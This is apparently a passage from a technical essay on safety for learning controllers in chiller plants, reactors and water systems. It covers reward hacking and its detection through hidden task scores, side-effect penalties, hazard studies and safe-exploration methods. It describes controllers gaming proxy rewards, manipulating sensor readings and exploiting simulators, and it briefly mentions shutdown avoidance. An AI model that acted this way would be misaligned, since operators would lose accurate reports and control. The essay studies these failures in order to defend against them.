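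Using several measures makes the target harder to hack. A controller that has to keep energy, temperature and humidity all within good ranges can't raise its score by overcooling. Someone still has to decide how much each measure counts, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a longer list is still hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the operator would. The list also leaves out harms that no instrument measures. One version of Liu and colleagues' method helps with the weights. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures, and trains the controller against the worst weights consistent with the proxy. The designers can then see which measure the controller is most likely to sacrifice. That seems useful for a plant, where the relevant measures are better known than their relative importance.

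The best defence is probably a task score that the operator logs and the controller never receives. For a building, it could combine the utility's energy bill with temperature and humidity readings that staff take by hand in random rooms. If 10% of the rooms are too warm, checking 30 at random will find at least one with probability $1-0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. Because the score measures the purpose more directly than the reward does, it can reveal a bad ratio, a manipulated sensor reading or a simulator exploit even if nobody predicted it.

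Detecting hacking without such a score is unreliable. Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad controllers by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report better results from a set of six detectors, some of which compare the proxy with a separately measured true objective. One detector raises an alarm when the correlation between the proxy and the true objective falls by more than 0.5. On 2,156 simulated episodes labelled by experts, 78% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 82% of the hacking. These figures may be too high, because the researchers tuned the alarm thresholds on the same episodes. The share of correct alarms would also be lower in a plant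 where hacking is rarer.

A hidden score stops being independent if engineers keep adjusting the controller until the score looks good, because they are then optimising it themselves. Someone who doesn't get credit for the energy savings should therefore be in charge of the score. A company as careless about supervision as Uber was could easily get this arrangement wrong.

### A trial that would settle the question

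The most informative trial would run at several plants and switch between the old rules and the learning controller in randomly chosen weeks. A separate team would log the hidden score. At first the controller would choose only a few setpoints, in coarse steps. Later it would choose more setpoints, in finer steps and with a longer planning horizon, but its limits would stay the same throughout.

If the results of Pan and colleagues carry over to real plants, the hidden score should rise at first and then drop, perhaps suddenly, while the metered target keeps improving. If the engineers are right, the two should improve together even in the last stage. Mixed results would still give some idea of how much authority a controller can have before its target becomes unreliable.

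Engineers could use the same plants to test directly for sensor hacking. They could make one thermometer read slightly low whenever a particular pump runs slowly, and use a second thermometer, which the controller can't read, to enforce the real limit. They would then see whether the controller starts to run that pump slowly more often, and how long the operators take to notice.

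## Side effects beyond the written limits

Even when every instrument is accurate, a controller can cut energy use and still ruin something that neither its reward nor its limits cover. The engineers assume that a mature plant's list of limits leaves out very little. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible disruption in a large environment. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, called writing out all the safety limits "labor-intensive and brittle".

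For their chiller trials, Luo and colleagues had to list every limit in advance. The building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but listing all the limits was much harder, and they had never needed to state them so exactly. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which could change over time.

Most of the mistakes Luo and colleagues describe were overly tight limits. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action, and others forbade actions that were routine under the old rules. Such mistakes are easy to find because the controller stops or misses obvious savings. A missing limit goes unnoticed until something breaks, so the fact that the team reported none is weak evidence that there were none.

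### One pass of a hazard study

Plant engineers don't write limits purely from memory. In the process industries, they often use a form of hazard analysis called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A small team of designers, operators and maintenance staff divides the plant's drawings into short stretches and examines each one using a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". One pass on a chiller plant might go like this:

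1. The team picks a stretch, in this case the pipe that carries chilled water through the first chiller.
2. It states what should happen there. Suppose that 1,000 gallons a minute should enter at 54°F and leave at 44°F.
3. It combines a guide word with a quantity. "Less" and "flow" give the deviation "less flow".
4. It lists possible causes, including a failed pump, a clogged strainer, or a controller that runs one pump when the chiller needs two.
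5. It works out the consequences if no safeguard acts. The water could freeze and burst the chiller's tubes.
6. It lists the existing safeguards, here the flow switch and the low-temperature cutout, and judges whether they are enough.
7. It assigns any further work to a named person, such as testing the flow switch every year or adding a minimum flow to the controller's limits. Then it moves on to "more flow".

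This is a good way to find harms that start with one thing going wrong, but it is weaker on combinations because the team usually examines one deviation at a time. The chiller controller had 12 settings. If each can be too high or too low, there are 24 single deviations, which take four hours to examine at ten minutes each. The 264 pairs would take 44 hours, and the 1,760 triples would take 293. No team will spend that long, so it relies on experience to choose which combinations to discuss, though experience is a poor guide to settings that no operator has tried together.

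Luo and colleagues list a range of 40 to 100°F for the tower water and 40 to 52°F for the chilled water. Those two ranges alone would allow tower water at 45°F with chilled water at 52°F. Many chillers need a minimum pressure difference between their hot and cold sides to keep refrigerant and oil moving, and very cold tower water reduces that difference. Chiller engineers know about this problem, and another of the plant's limits may have prevented it. But a combination of four or five settings could cause damage that no engineer has seen. Leveson's method is somewhat better because analysts ask in what circumstances each command would be unsafe, but they still have to think of those circumstances.

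Limits on slow damage are also hard to write, but not impossible. Luo and colleagues had a rule that chillers must not turn on and off more than once every two hours, which limits wear. Another rule required balancing the chillers' running time over several weeks. The controller would have had to predict weeks ahead to follow that rule, so the team did not let it choose the order in which chillers start and stop. Taking a setting away from the controller is sensible when nobody can turn the limit into something the controller can check.

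Sometimes engineers add a limit only after the harm it is meant to prevent has happened. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. After that, its software checked the area the base would sweep before every move. A robot arm in the same project hit a camera with its elbow before it was given a rule against unusual postures. A dented cabinet costs little, but plant operators who learned about frozen tubes this way would lose a chiller.

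### Forbidding a harm or pricing it

Once someone has named a harm, the designer can forbid it with a hard limit or discourage it with a penalty. A hard limit rules out any action that takes a quantity past a fixed value. A penalty subtracts from the reward for each unit of harm, so the controller still causes the harm when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

Suppose a cooling plant can use setting A, which relies more on fans, or setting B, which relies more on evaporation. B saves 50 kWh over A but evaporates one more cubic metre of water. At \$0.10 per kWh the saving is worth \$5. If water costs $w$ dollars per cubic metre, B's advantage is

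$$50 \times 0.10 - w = 5 - w.$$

If a controller's objective includes the cost of water, it picks B when water costs less than \$5 per cubic metre. If the objective leaves that cost out, the controller always picks B, even in a drought.

| Design | Water at \$3 | Water at \$8 |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for water | B | B |
| Charge for water at its price | B | A |
| Hard limit that rules out B | A | A |

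The hard limit wastes \$2 when water is cheap, and the controller with no charge for water wastes \$3 when water is expensive. A correct price is therefore better for something a plant uses up in normal operation, while a hard limit is better for a harm that no energy saving could justify, such as a burst chiller.

Water has a price, but most other harms don't, which helps explain why Luo and colleagues found penalty values so hard to get, even though small violations of their limits on sensor readings were acceptable. A building manager would have to say how many dollars or kilowatt-hours it is worth to avoid an hour of supply water one degree too warm, and few could say whether the right penalty is \$4 or \$6. Yet if letting the water warm by one degree saves \$5 an hour, the controller will break the limit all day with a \$4 penalty and never with a \$6 penalty.

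Some methods find the price automatically. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, review several for controlling power grids. The operator states how much total harm $d$ is acceptable over a run, and the program adjusts the price $\lambda$ after measuring the actual harm $C$. In its simplest form the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\bigr),$$

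where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises when the controller does too much harm and falls when it does less than allowed. This replaces a question that managers can't answer with one they might be able to. However, Bui and colleagues note that these methods need careful tuning, and that some can oscillate if the penalties adjust badly.

A limit on a total or average can also allow extreme values for short periods. If a building received water at 60°F for one hour and at 44°F for the other 23, the day's average would be 44.7°F, which is within a limit of 45°F. Bui and colleagues distinguish limits on the total from limits that must hold at every step, and say the second kind is crucial for many power-system applications.

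A penalty may also come too late to prevent harm, because a controller that learns by trial and error has to incur the penalty before it learns to avoid it. In simulations for *MoDem-V2* (2023), researchers penalised a robot for high torque and varied the size of the penalty over three orders of magnitude. The penalty helped later in training but did not prevent a large spike in torque at the start, and it did little to reduce safety violations overall. The robot never learned the hardest of four tasks, turning an object in the hand. Enforcing limits during learning requires other methods, from safe exploration.

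All these approaches require someone to name the harm first. A perfect price for water does nothing to protect a bearing.

### A general penalty for changing things

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, so that the designer would not have to list every object a robot must not break. They hoped a program could learn such a penalty from many tasks, since a painting robot, a cleaning robot and a factory robot should all avoid knocking over similar objects.

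They also suggested discouraging a robot from entering situations where it could easily do harm. For example, it should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. Ten years later, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reported similar tests on a real robot arm controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one trial, the task was to carry a cup of water over a bare memory module, and in another it was to wipe such a module with a wet tissue. The model repeated the unsafe behaviour it had shown in simulation. One trial per task can't give a failure rate, but the results show that even a very capable model can fail to apply an obvious limit that the instruction left out.

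The difficulty is defining change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the problem into two choices. At each step the system receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $s'$ is the baseline, the state that the program compares with the real one. The deviation measure $d$ measures how different the two states are, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference matters. With a suitable $\beta$, a robot will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward.

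A baseline is necessary because the world changes by itself. A system that compares everything with the starting state has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With two of the three deviation measures they tested, the system took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

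Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the system had never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, the system earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. It collected the reward, then put the vase back to break, which avoided a penalty because the vase would have broken without the system. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing instead of its latest action. This penalises each change only once, so the system gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

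For the deviation measure, they proposed relative reachability. It is the average loss in the system's ability to get to other states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states and $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the system can reach $x$ from $s$ and 0 if it can't (a discounted version gives values in between). Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one because it makes more states unreachable. A simpler measure that only asks whether the system can get back to the baseline gives the same maximum penalty in both cases.

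Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related method, attainable utility preservation. Their motivating example was a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a badly specified reward. Their method gives the program some additional reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$ and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

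$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{scale}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best total reward available under $R_i$ after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and the scale keeps the penalty comparable between situations. Breaking equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty even if no $R_i$ is defined in terms of equipment. The additional rewards could be random, and as few as five were enough. The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly to discourage a system from avoiding shutdown.

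The weight $\lambda$ is again hard to choose. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, a system with $\lambda$ above 1 never completed its task. They suggested starting with a high value and lowering it until the system does something useful. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically to keep violations below a chosen rate. They tested this on coding tasks and text games rather than machines.

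### Why doing nothing is a bad baseline for a reactor

A system that does nothing in a gridworld usually stays where it is, but in a plant, doing nothing can be the most dangerous option. For example, a controller may keep coolant flowing through a chemical reactor that produces heat. If "doing nothing" means sending no coolant, the reactor overheats.

Suppose the plant has 100 useful operating conditions. It can reach all of them if the controller cools the reactor normally, 80 if the controller cools it but ruins a standby pump, and only five of those 80 if the coolant stops. The table gives the unscaled penalties. The attainable utility penalties are based on one additional reward for each condition, worth 1 if the plant can reach that condition.

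| Action | Relative reachability, compared with stopping the coolant | Attainable utility, compared with stopping the coolant | Either method, compared with normal cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool normally | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cool, but ruin the pump | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Stop the coolant | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

With the wrong baseline, relative reachability lets the controller ruin the pump without penalty, because the plant is still in better condition than if the reactor had overheated. Attainable utility does even worse, giving normal cooling the largest penalty and stopping the coolant none.

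Krakovna and colleagues recognised this problem. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so their method would not penalise the system for spilling coffee in the car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also points out that doing nothing is not always safe. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but Krakovna and colleagues thought such a baseline could be hard to define without reference to the particular task.

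A plant has the advantage that its baseline can be specific to its task. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the system with a policy known to be safe but not very efficient, and the plant's old rules can again fill that role. This baseline discourages useful discoveries, and if the old rules slowly wear out a pump, a controller that causes the same wear gets no penalty. Still, it seems a far better baseline than doing nothing.

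No published trial seems to have tested relative reachability or attainable utility preservation on physical equipment. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues said is not practical beyond gridworlds. If each of the chiller plant's 50 sensor values could take only ten levels, there would be $10^{50}$ states. An approximation using a few hundred representative conditions might work, but someone would have to choose them, and an unusual harm might not affect any of them.

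Another method, tested on two small mobile robots, divides a joint penalty for side effects between the robots according to blame. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) reports that the robots encountered side effects in about 10% of states, compared with 40% when they did not account for them, in a layout where side effects could not be avoided entirely. The reduction is large, but the method is closer to penalizing specific side effects than to penalizing side effects in general.

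### A security agent that resets running equipment

A recent system from KTH, a Swedish university, shows how much can depend on the size of a few penalties. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent trained to defend an industrial network against hackers. The network has three supervisory computers and two industrial controllers, each running a water tank. The agent can't see the attacker, so every 30 seconds it uses six counts of network traffic to estimate how far an attack has progressed. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and login details, which can briefly interrupt operations.

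Le and Stadler set the agent's priorities with a table of penalties. The agent loses 2 points for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a process, and 10 per 30-second period for each process the attacker has corrupted. It loses 12 points in total for a full reset. It also loses points for each computer the attacker has scanned or broken into.

These penalties can make frequent resets worthwhile. A process that stays corrupted for another five minutes incurs a penalty of 100, while a reset incurs 3. On a rough calculation that ignores further attacks, a reset is therefore worthwhile if the chance of corruption is above 3%. An agent acting at that threshold would interrupt a healthy process 97 times out of 100. That may be acceptable for a water tank, but resetting a reactor halfway through a hot batch could be more dangerous than the attack. The table sets the penalty for a reset at 3 whatever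 the process is doing.

Le and Stadler tested the agent on an emulated network with simulated tanks. Against three kinds of attacker, the best version performed almost as well as one that could see everything. But they scored it with the same cost function they had used to train it, so the result can't reveal a harm that the function leaves out. They say the work does not yet consider operational safety. They plan to include safety limits in a later study on an industrial testbed, which seems the right order, since nobody should connect the present agent to a working plant.

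### Counting the harms nobody listed

The size of the gap in a list of limits is something engineers could estimate before a controller starts running. Two teams would carry out separate hazard studies of the same plant. If one finds $n_1$ hazards, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one list has 40 hazards, the other has 45 and 30 appear on both, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 55 between them, so about five are missing. That estimate is probably too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards. It would help if one team included someone who knows how learning controllers behave.

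The next step would be to run two identical chillers for a year or more, one under the old rules and one under the learning controller, with similar loads. Maintenance staff who don't know which is which would record things that no limit covers, such as vibration, metal particles in the oil and water use. Someone would also record every limit the engineers add after the start, and why. If the two chillers wear at similar rates and the engineers add few limits, the engineers' view is right for this kind of plant. If the learning controller's chiller wears out faster while staying within every limit, Amodei and colleagues' worry is justified even for a simple plant with a clear target.

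Comparisons of hard limits, prices and impact penalties should start in a simulator, because some of the controllers will do damage. One group would build several harms into the simulated plant without telling the group that designs the controllers. The test would measure how many of these harms each design avoids and how much of the energy saving it gives up. An impact penalty that uses the old rules as its baseline would be worth trying on real equipment if it avoids harms that the written limits miss and keeps most of the saving.

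## Safe exploration on a running plant

A badly designed controller does no real damage in a simulator, but many plants don't have an accurate simulator. To improve on the existing control rules at those plants, a controller has to try new actions on equipment that people are using, and one bad trial could freeze a chiller. Its trials must therefore be informative but mild enough to do no harm.

### Small planned changes in a factory

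Chemical manufacturers faced this problem long before machine learning. In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) argued that a factory should produce information about how to improve its product as well as the product itself. Technical staff were scarce, so he designed a method that the plant's own personnel could use during normal production. They make planned changes to the settings, small enough not to spoil the product, and repeat them until the effects stand out from the noise. Then they move the settings in the direction that worked better.

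A typical scheme for two settings, such as a reactor's temperature and flow, has five conditions. One is the present pair of settings, and the others are the corners of a small rectangle around it. A cycle is one run at each condition. After $n$ cycles, the estimated effect of temperature is the average yield at the two hotter corners minus the average at the two cooler ones. If single runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of this estimate is

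$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the effect is half of $\sigma$ and the staff want it to be twice the standard error before they act. They need 16 cycles, or 80 runs. If they halve the temperature change to be safer, the effect also roughly halves, and they need 64 cycles, or 320 runs, which makes the gentler trial much slower.

The method also assumes that nothing changes abruptly inside the rectangle. This is usually reasonable near settings that the plant has used for years. But above a certain temperature, some reactors produce heat faster than the coolant can remove it, so even a small step is unsafe if it crosses that temperature.

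Lowe (1974) looked at uses of evolutionary operation in chemical manufacturing and suggested reasons why it was not widely used. He knew of only one modified version that anyone had used to any extent. Slowness seems a likely obstacle in a plant with many settings. Trying twelve settings at a high and a low value each gives 4,096 combinations. Testing a well-chosen fraction of them can be enough, but the weather and the load on a cooling plant keep changing during the tests. A learning controller could in principle do better because it can learn from every five-minute sample, whatever the conditions were.

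### How the chiller controller chose its trials

Luo and colleagues called their learning algorithm BCOOLER. It repeats the following steps:

1. Every day, the ten neural networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty retrain on the data collected so far. For any action, each network predicts the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each limited sensor reading will reach in that time.
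2. Every five minutes, the program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect all the limits on actions. Most candidate values for a continuous setting, such as a temperature, are close to its current value, and a few are further away.
3. The program discards every candidate that the networks predict will break a limit on a sensor reading, after adding a margin for uncertainty.
4. In 95% of cases, the program exploits what it has learned. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty.
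5. In the other 5%, the program explores. It now gives uncertain actions a bonus and draws one at random, with better scores making an action more likely.
6. The building management system checks the action and passes it to the equipment. The results become training data for the next day.

Let $\mu_E$ be the average of the ten energy predictions, $\sigma_E$ their standard deviation and $\alpha$ the weight on uncertainty. Exploiting and exploring then use

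$$a_{\text{exploit}}=\arg\min_a\,(\mu_E+\alpha\sigma_E),\qquad P_{\text{explore}}(a)\propto e^{-\beta(\mu_E-\alpha\sigma_E)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the random draw favours good scores. Uncertainty about energy counts against an action when the controller exploits and in its favour when it explores. Uncertainty about a limit always counts against it.

Consider three candidates when the water must stay at or below 7.0°C and $\alpha$ is 2. Lower energy scores are better.

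| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted temperature, °C | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Standard deviation, °C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Temperature plus margin, °C | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Predicted energy | 50 | 45 | 48 |
| Standard deviation of energy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Score for exploiting | 52 | removed | 54 |
| Score for exploring | 48 | removed | 42 |

The program removes B, which has the lowest predicted energy use, because its temperature might exceed the limit. When exploiting, the program picks A, even though C has a lower predicted energy use, because the networks' predictions for A vary less. When exploring, it favours C, which could turn out to be much better than A, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would choose C about 65% of the time.

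In the live trials, $\alpha$ was only 1. B's temperature plus margin would then be exactly 7.0°C, so B would pass the filter and the program would choose it when exploiting. If errors were normally distributed with these standard deviations, B would have a 16% chance of exceeding the limit, whereas an $\alpha$ of 2 would exclude any action with more than about a 2.3% chance of doing so. Luo and colleagues could accept a fairly low $\alpha$ because the building managers tolerated small violations of the limits on sensor readings, but a chemical reactor might need a much higher one.

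### Networks that ignored the actions

The filter assumes that the ten networks' predictions will differ for an action whose effects they haven't learned. Luo and colleagues found that their networks' predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all. Their historical records came from the old rules, which were fully deterministic, and many of the actions never changed, so the networks could predict energy use well from conditions such as weather and load. Ten such networks would probably make similar predictions for an action that nobody had ever tried, and the margin for uncertainty would then be too small.

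Ordinary measures of accuracy didn't reveal this fault, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. To test this, the team took a recorded situation with two chillers, changed the number to one, and compared the change in the prediction with the expected change. With early networks, the prediction often didn't change at all. The team eventually tested a few dozen relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new version.

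Giving the networks fewer inputs helped. The team kept 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and chose separate inputs for different groups of predictions. But the networks still couldn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team then trained them only on data from BCOOLER's operation. The old rules had produced about ten times as much data, but BCOOLER's data were more useful because its actions varied.

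The central difficulty of safe exploration is that a controller needs an accurate model to rule out dangerous trials, but needs varied trials to get an accurate model. BCOOLER could start with a poor model because the fixed ranges, the building management system's checks and the option of returning to the old rules would still work if all ten networks were wrong. Choosing most candidates close to the current settings probably helped too, for the same reason it helped Box.

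### Two live tests

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. The learning controller and the old rules alternated days, so both ran under a similar mix of weather and weekly routines. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each handover because the plant was still responding to the previous day's settings.

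The team also grouped the hourly results by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the two controllers only within each group, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant spent in each group. This is much more informative than comparing a new controller with last year's energy bill. The team had also tuned the old rules before the tests, which made them harder for BCOOLER to beat than the rules at an average plant.

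BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved the most in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days the machines ran near full capacity, which left little to optimise. The tests took place between the hot and cool seasons, so the saving over a full year could differ, especially in a hot climate.

The savings grew during the tests. Exploration may have improved the controller, but the team also fixed software problems along the way, and the autumn weather may have left more room for savings. Luo and colleagues had no time to run a second version of BCOOLER for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much exploration contributed to the 9% and 13% savings.

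BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time and violated the limits about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Some violations happened because the written limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The published results are averages over a whole experiment, which can hide a brief but large violation, and they don't separate exploratory actions from the rest.

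At one action every five minutes, a 5% exploration rate means about 14 exploratory actions a day. BCOOLER ran on half the days, so each site probably had around 650 in three months. Luo and colleagues report no damaged equipment. If none of the roughly 1,300 exploratory actions at the two sites did serious harm, the true rate of serious harm per exploratory action could still be as high as one in 430, using the standard 95% upper bound of $3/n$ for an event that never occurred in $n$ trials. The tests therefore show that a learning controller can explore on a chiller plant for a few months without obvious trouble, but not that it could do so for years at hundreds of plants.

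The alternating days also can't reveal which controller causes slow damage. Two hours is long enough for the water temperatures to settle, but a worn bearing is still worn when the old rules take over the next morning.

### Fixes made by hand

Some of BCOOLER's good behaviour came from hand-written rules. Under the two-hour limit on switching, a controller could turn a chiller off only if it could predict that the others would handle the load for that long, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on past data and on what engineers considered safe, and let the networks choose the remaining settings.

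Other fixes changed limits that were too tight. When the filter discarded every candidate, the team found which limits conflicted and worked with Trane to change them. The team also regularly compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the old rules, found good actions that BCOOLER wasn't allowed to take, and relaxed the limits that forbade them.

Relaxing a limit is also a kind of exploration, because it lets the controller try actions it couldn't before. The risk was probably small in these cases, because the actions had already been used under the old rules. The risk would be larger if a team relaxed a limit merely because a new action looked efficient. The experiment tested the controller together with engineers who watched it closely, so it doesn't show how safely BCOOLER would explore without them.

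### Correcting an action before it reaches the plant

BCOOLER discards risky candidate actions and chooses from the rest. Other methods let the controller propose any action, then change it just enough to make it safe.

A control barrier function describes the safe region by a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and some applications, including a robot that has to walk across stepping stones. The usual version needs a model of how the state $x$ changes when the controller takes action $a$:

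$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,a.$$

If the controller proposes $a_{\text{prop}}$, a filter sends the equipment the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_a\,\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,a)\ge-\kappa\,h(x).$$

The state can approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. For a temperature limit of 7.0°C, we can use $h=7.0-T$. The temperature may then rise by at most $\kappa(7.0-T)$ per minute. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the fastest permitted rise is 0.05°C per minute at 6.5°C and 0.01°C per minute at 6.9°C. At 7.0°C the permitted rise is zero, so the temperature never crosses the limit, whatever the learning controller proposes.

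The proof is only as good as $f$ and $g$. Suppose that the building warms the water by 0.02°C per minute more than the model assumes. The filter then permits a rise that is always 0.02°C per minute faster than intended, and the temperature can settle at 7.2°C:

$$0.1\,(7.0-T)+0.02=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=7.2.$$

A designer who knows the largest possible error can add a margin for it, but the guarantee then depends on how that error was estimated.

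The equipment also has to be able to carry out the correction. If the temperature is rising and the chiller is already at full power, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. *Control Barrier Functions* treats equipment limits separately for this reason. It also extends the theory to cases where an action affects the limited quantity only indirectly, such as when a valve changes a flow and only later a temperature. The simple condition doesn't work in these cases because the action has no immediate effect on $h$.

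Barrier functions work well for vehicles and robots because physics provides good equations for how these machines move. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of barrier functions on a jet, the VISTA F-16. A chiller plant in a busy building is less predictable than a vehicle or robot.

A learned safety layer replaces the physical equations with a neural network. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal and colleagues, 2018) describes one that predicts a limited reading $c$ at the next step as

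$$c(s_{t+1})\approx c(s_t)+g(s_t)^{\top}a_t.$$

Here $g$ is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action moves the reading. This $g$ has nothing to do with the one in the barrier function. If the predicted reading exceeds the limit $u$, the layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

$$a^*=a-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{c(s_t)+g^{\top}a-u}{g^{\top}g}\right).$$

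Suppose the water is at 6.8°C, the limit is 7.0°C, and the controller's next action would raise a setpoint by 0.5°C. If $g$ is 0.6, the predicted temperature is 7.1°C. The layer cuts the increase to about 0.33°C, which brings the prediction down to 7.0°C. If the true effect is 0.9, the water still reaches 7.1°C.

The formula is simple and therefore fast to compute, but it assumes that the reading responds linearly to the action and within one step. A cooling plant may take much longer, since a building can keep warming for an hour after someone changes the water temperature. The formula also assumes that an action risks breaking only one limit at a time. Reducing the flow through a chiller could break both the minimum flow limit and the room temperature limit, and correcting for the worse problem might not fix the other.

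Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In one, the layer steers a spaceship away from the walls of a corridor. Their videos colour the ship redder when the correction is larger, and the red appears less often as the learning program learns the manoeuvres itself. This is encouraging, but crashing a simulated ship does no damage. On a plant, the network needs data from varied actions before it can correct anything reliably, so the designers face the same problem as Luo and colleagues did with their historical records.

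### When no safe action is left

An action can be safe now and still leave the controller with no safe action later. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) examines this problem for a program that combines machine-learned advice with a trusted older policy. The paper points out that a natural design, replacing the advice at each step with an action that currently satisfies the safety limit, can fail because at a later step there may be no such action.

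For example, a town's water tank holds 120 cubic metres and must never hold less than 100. Electricity is expensive, so the controller waits before pumping. In the next hour the town uses 80 cubic metres, but the pumps can deliver only 50, which leaves 90 in the tank. The tank was above its minimum when the controller decided to wait, but once demand rose, no action could keep it there.

When the set was empty, BCOOLER gave control back to the old rules. That works for a chiller plant if the old rules can recover from whatever state the plant is in at the handover. But they can't refill a tank faster than the pumps allow. A safe method therefore has to avoid states from which recovery is impossible, which requires predicting far enough ahead and knowing the worst demand that could occur.

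### Moving outwards from a known safe setting

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, is a form of safe Bayesian optimisation. Like evolutionary operation, it starts from a setting known to be safe and gradually moves outwards. It uses a Gaussian process to determine how far to move. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untested ones.

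Let $m(x)$ be the true margin at setting $x$, meaning how far the plant stays below its limit. A setting is safe if $m(x)\ge 0$. After $t$ trials, the model gives a lower bound

$$\ell_t(x)=\mu_t(x)-\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ controls how cautious the bound is. If the margin can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the setting, the method can expand its set of safe settings $S_t$ to

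$$S_{t+1}=\bigcup_{x\in S_t}\{x' : \ell_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge 0\}.$$

Any of several settings in this set might be the best, and others might make the set larger if a trial goes well. SafeOpt tests whichever of these has the most uncertain result. Unlike BCOOLER, it doesn't explore at random.

Suppose a chiller setpoint of 6.0°C leaves a margin of at least 0.6°C, and the designers believe $L$ is 1.5. SafeOpt can then try setpoints up to 6.4°C, because the margin should shrink by no more than $1.5\times0.4=0.6$. If the margin is exactly 0.6°C and actually shrinks at a rate of 3, the plant will exceed its limit by 0.6°C at 6.4°C. With the correct $L$ of 3, SafeOpt would have stopped at 6.2°C.

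The designers can't learn $L$ from the first few trials, since the steep part may lie among settings they haven't tested. They can choose a very high value to be safe, but then SafeOpt moves in tiny steps and may need months to find anything useful. Evolutionary operation has the same trade-off between safety and speed.

SafeOpt guarantees that, with a chosen high probability, none of its trials will break the limit. For this to hold, the starting setting must be safe, the designers must have correct bounds on how irregular the margin is and on the measurement noise, and the margin must not change over time. The last condition is hard to meet in a chiller plant, where dirt builds up in the heat exchangers and the load changes every day. Designers can add the weather and load as inputs, but each extra input adds combinations to explore. The method therefore seems better suited to tuning the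 three constants of a PID loop than to choosing all 12 of a chiller plant's settings.

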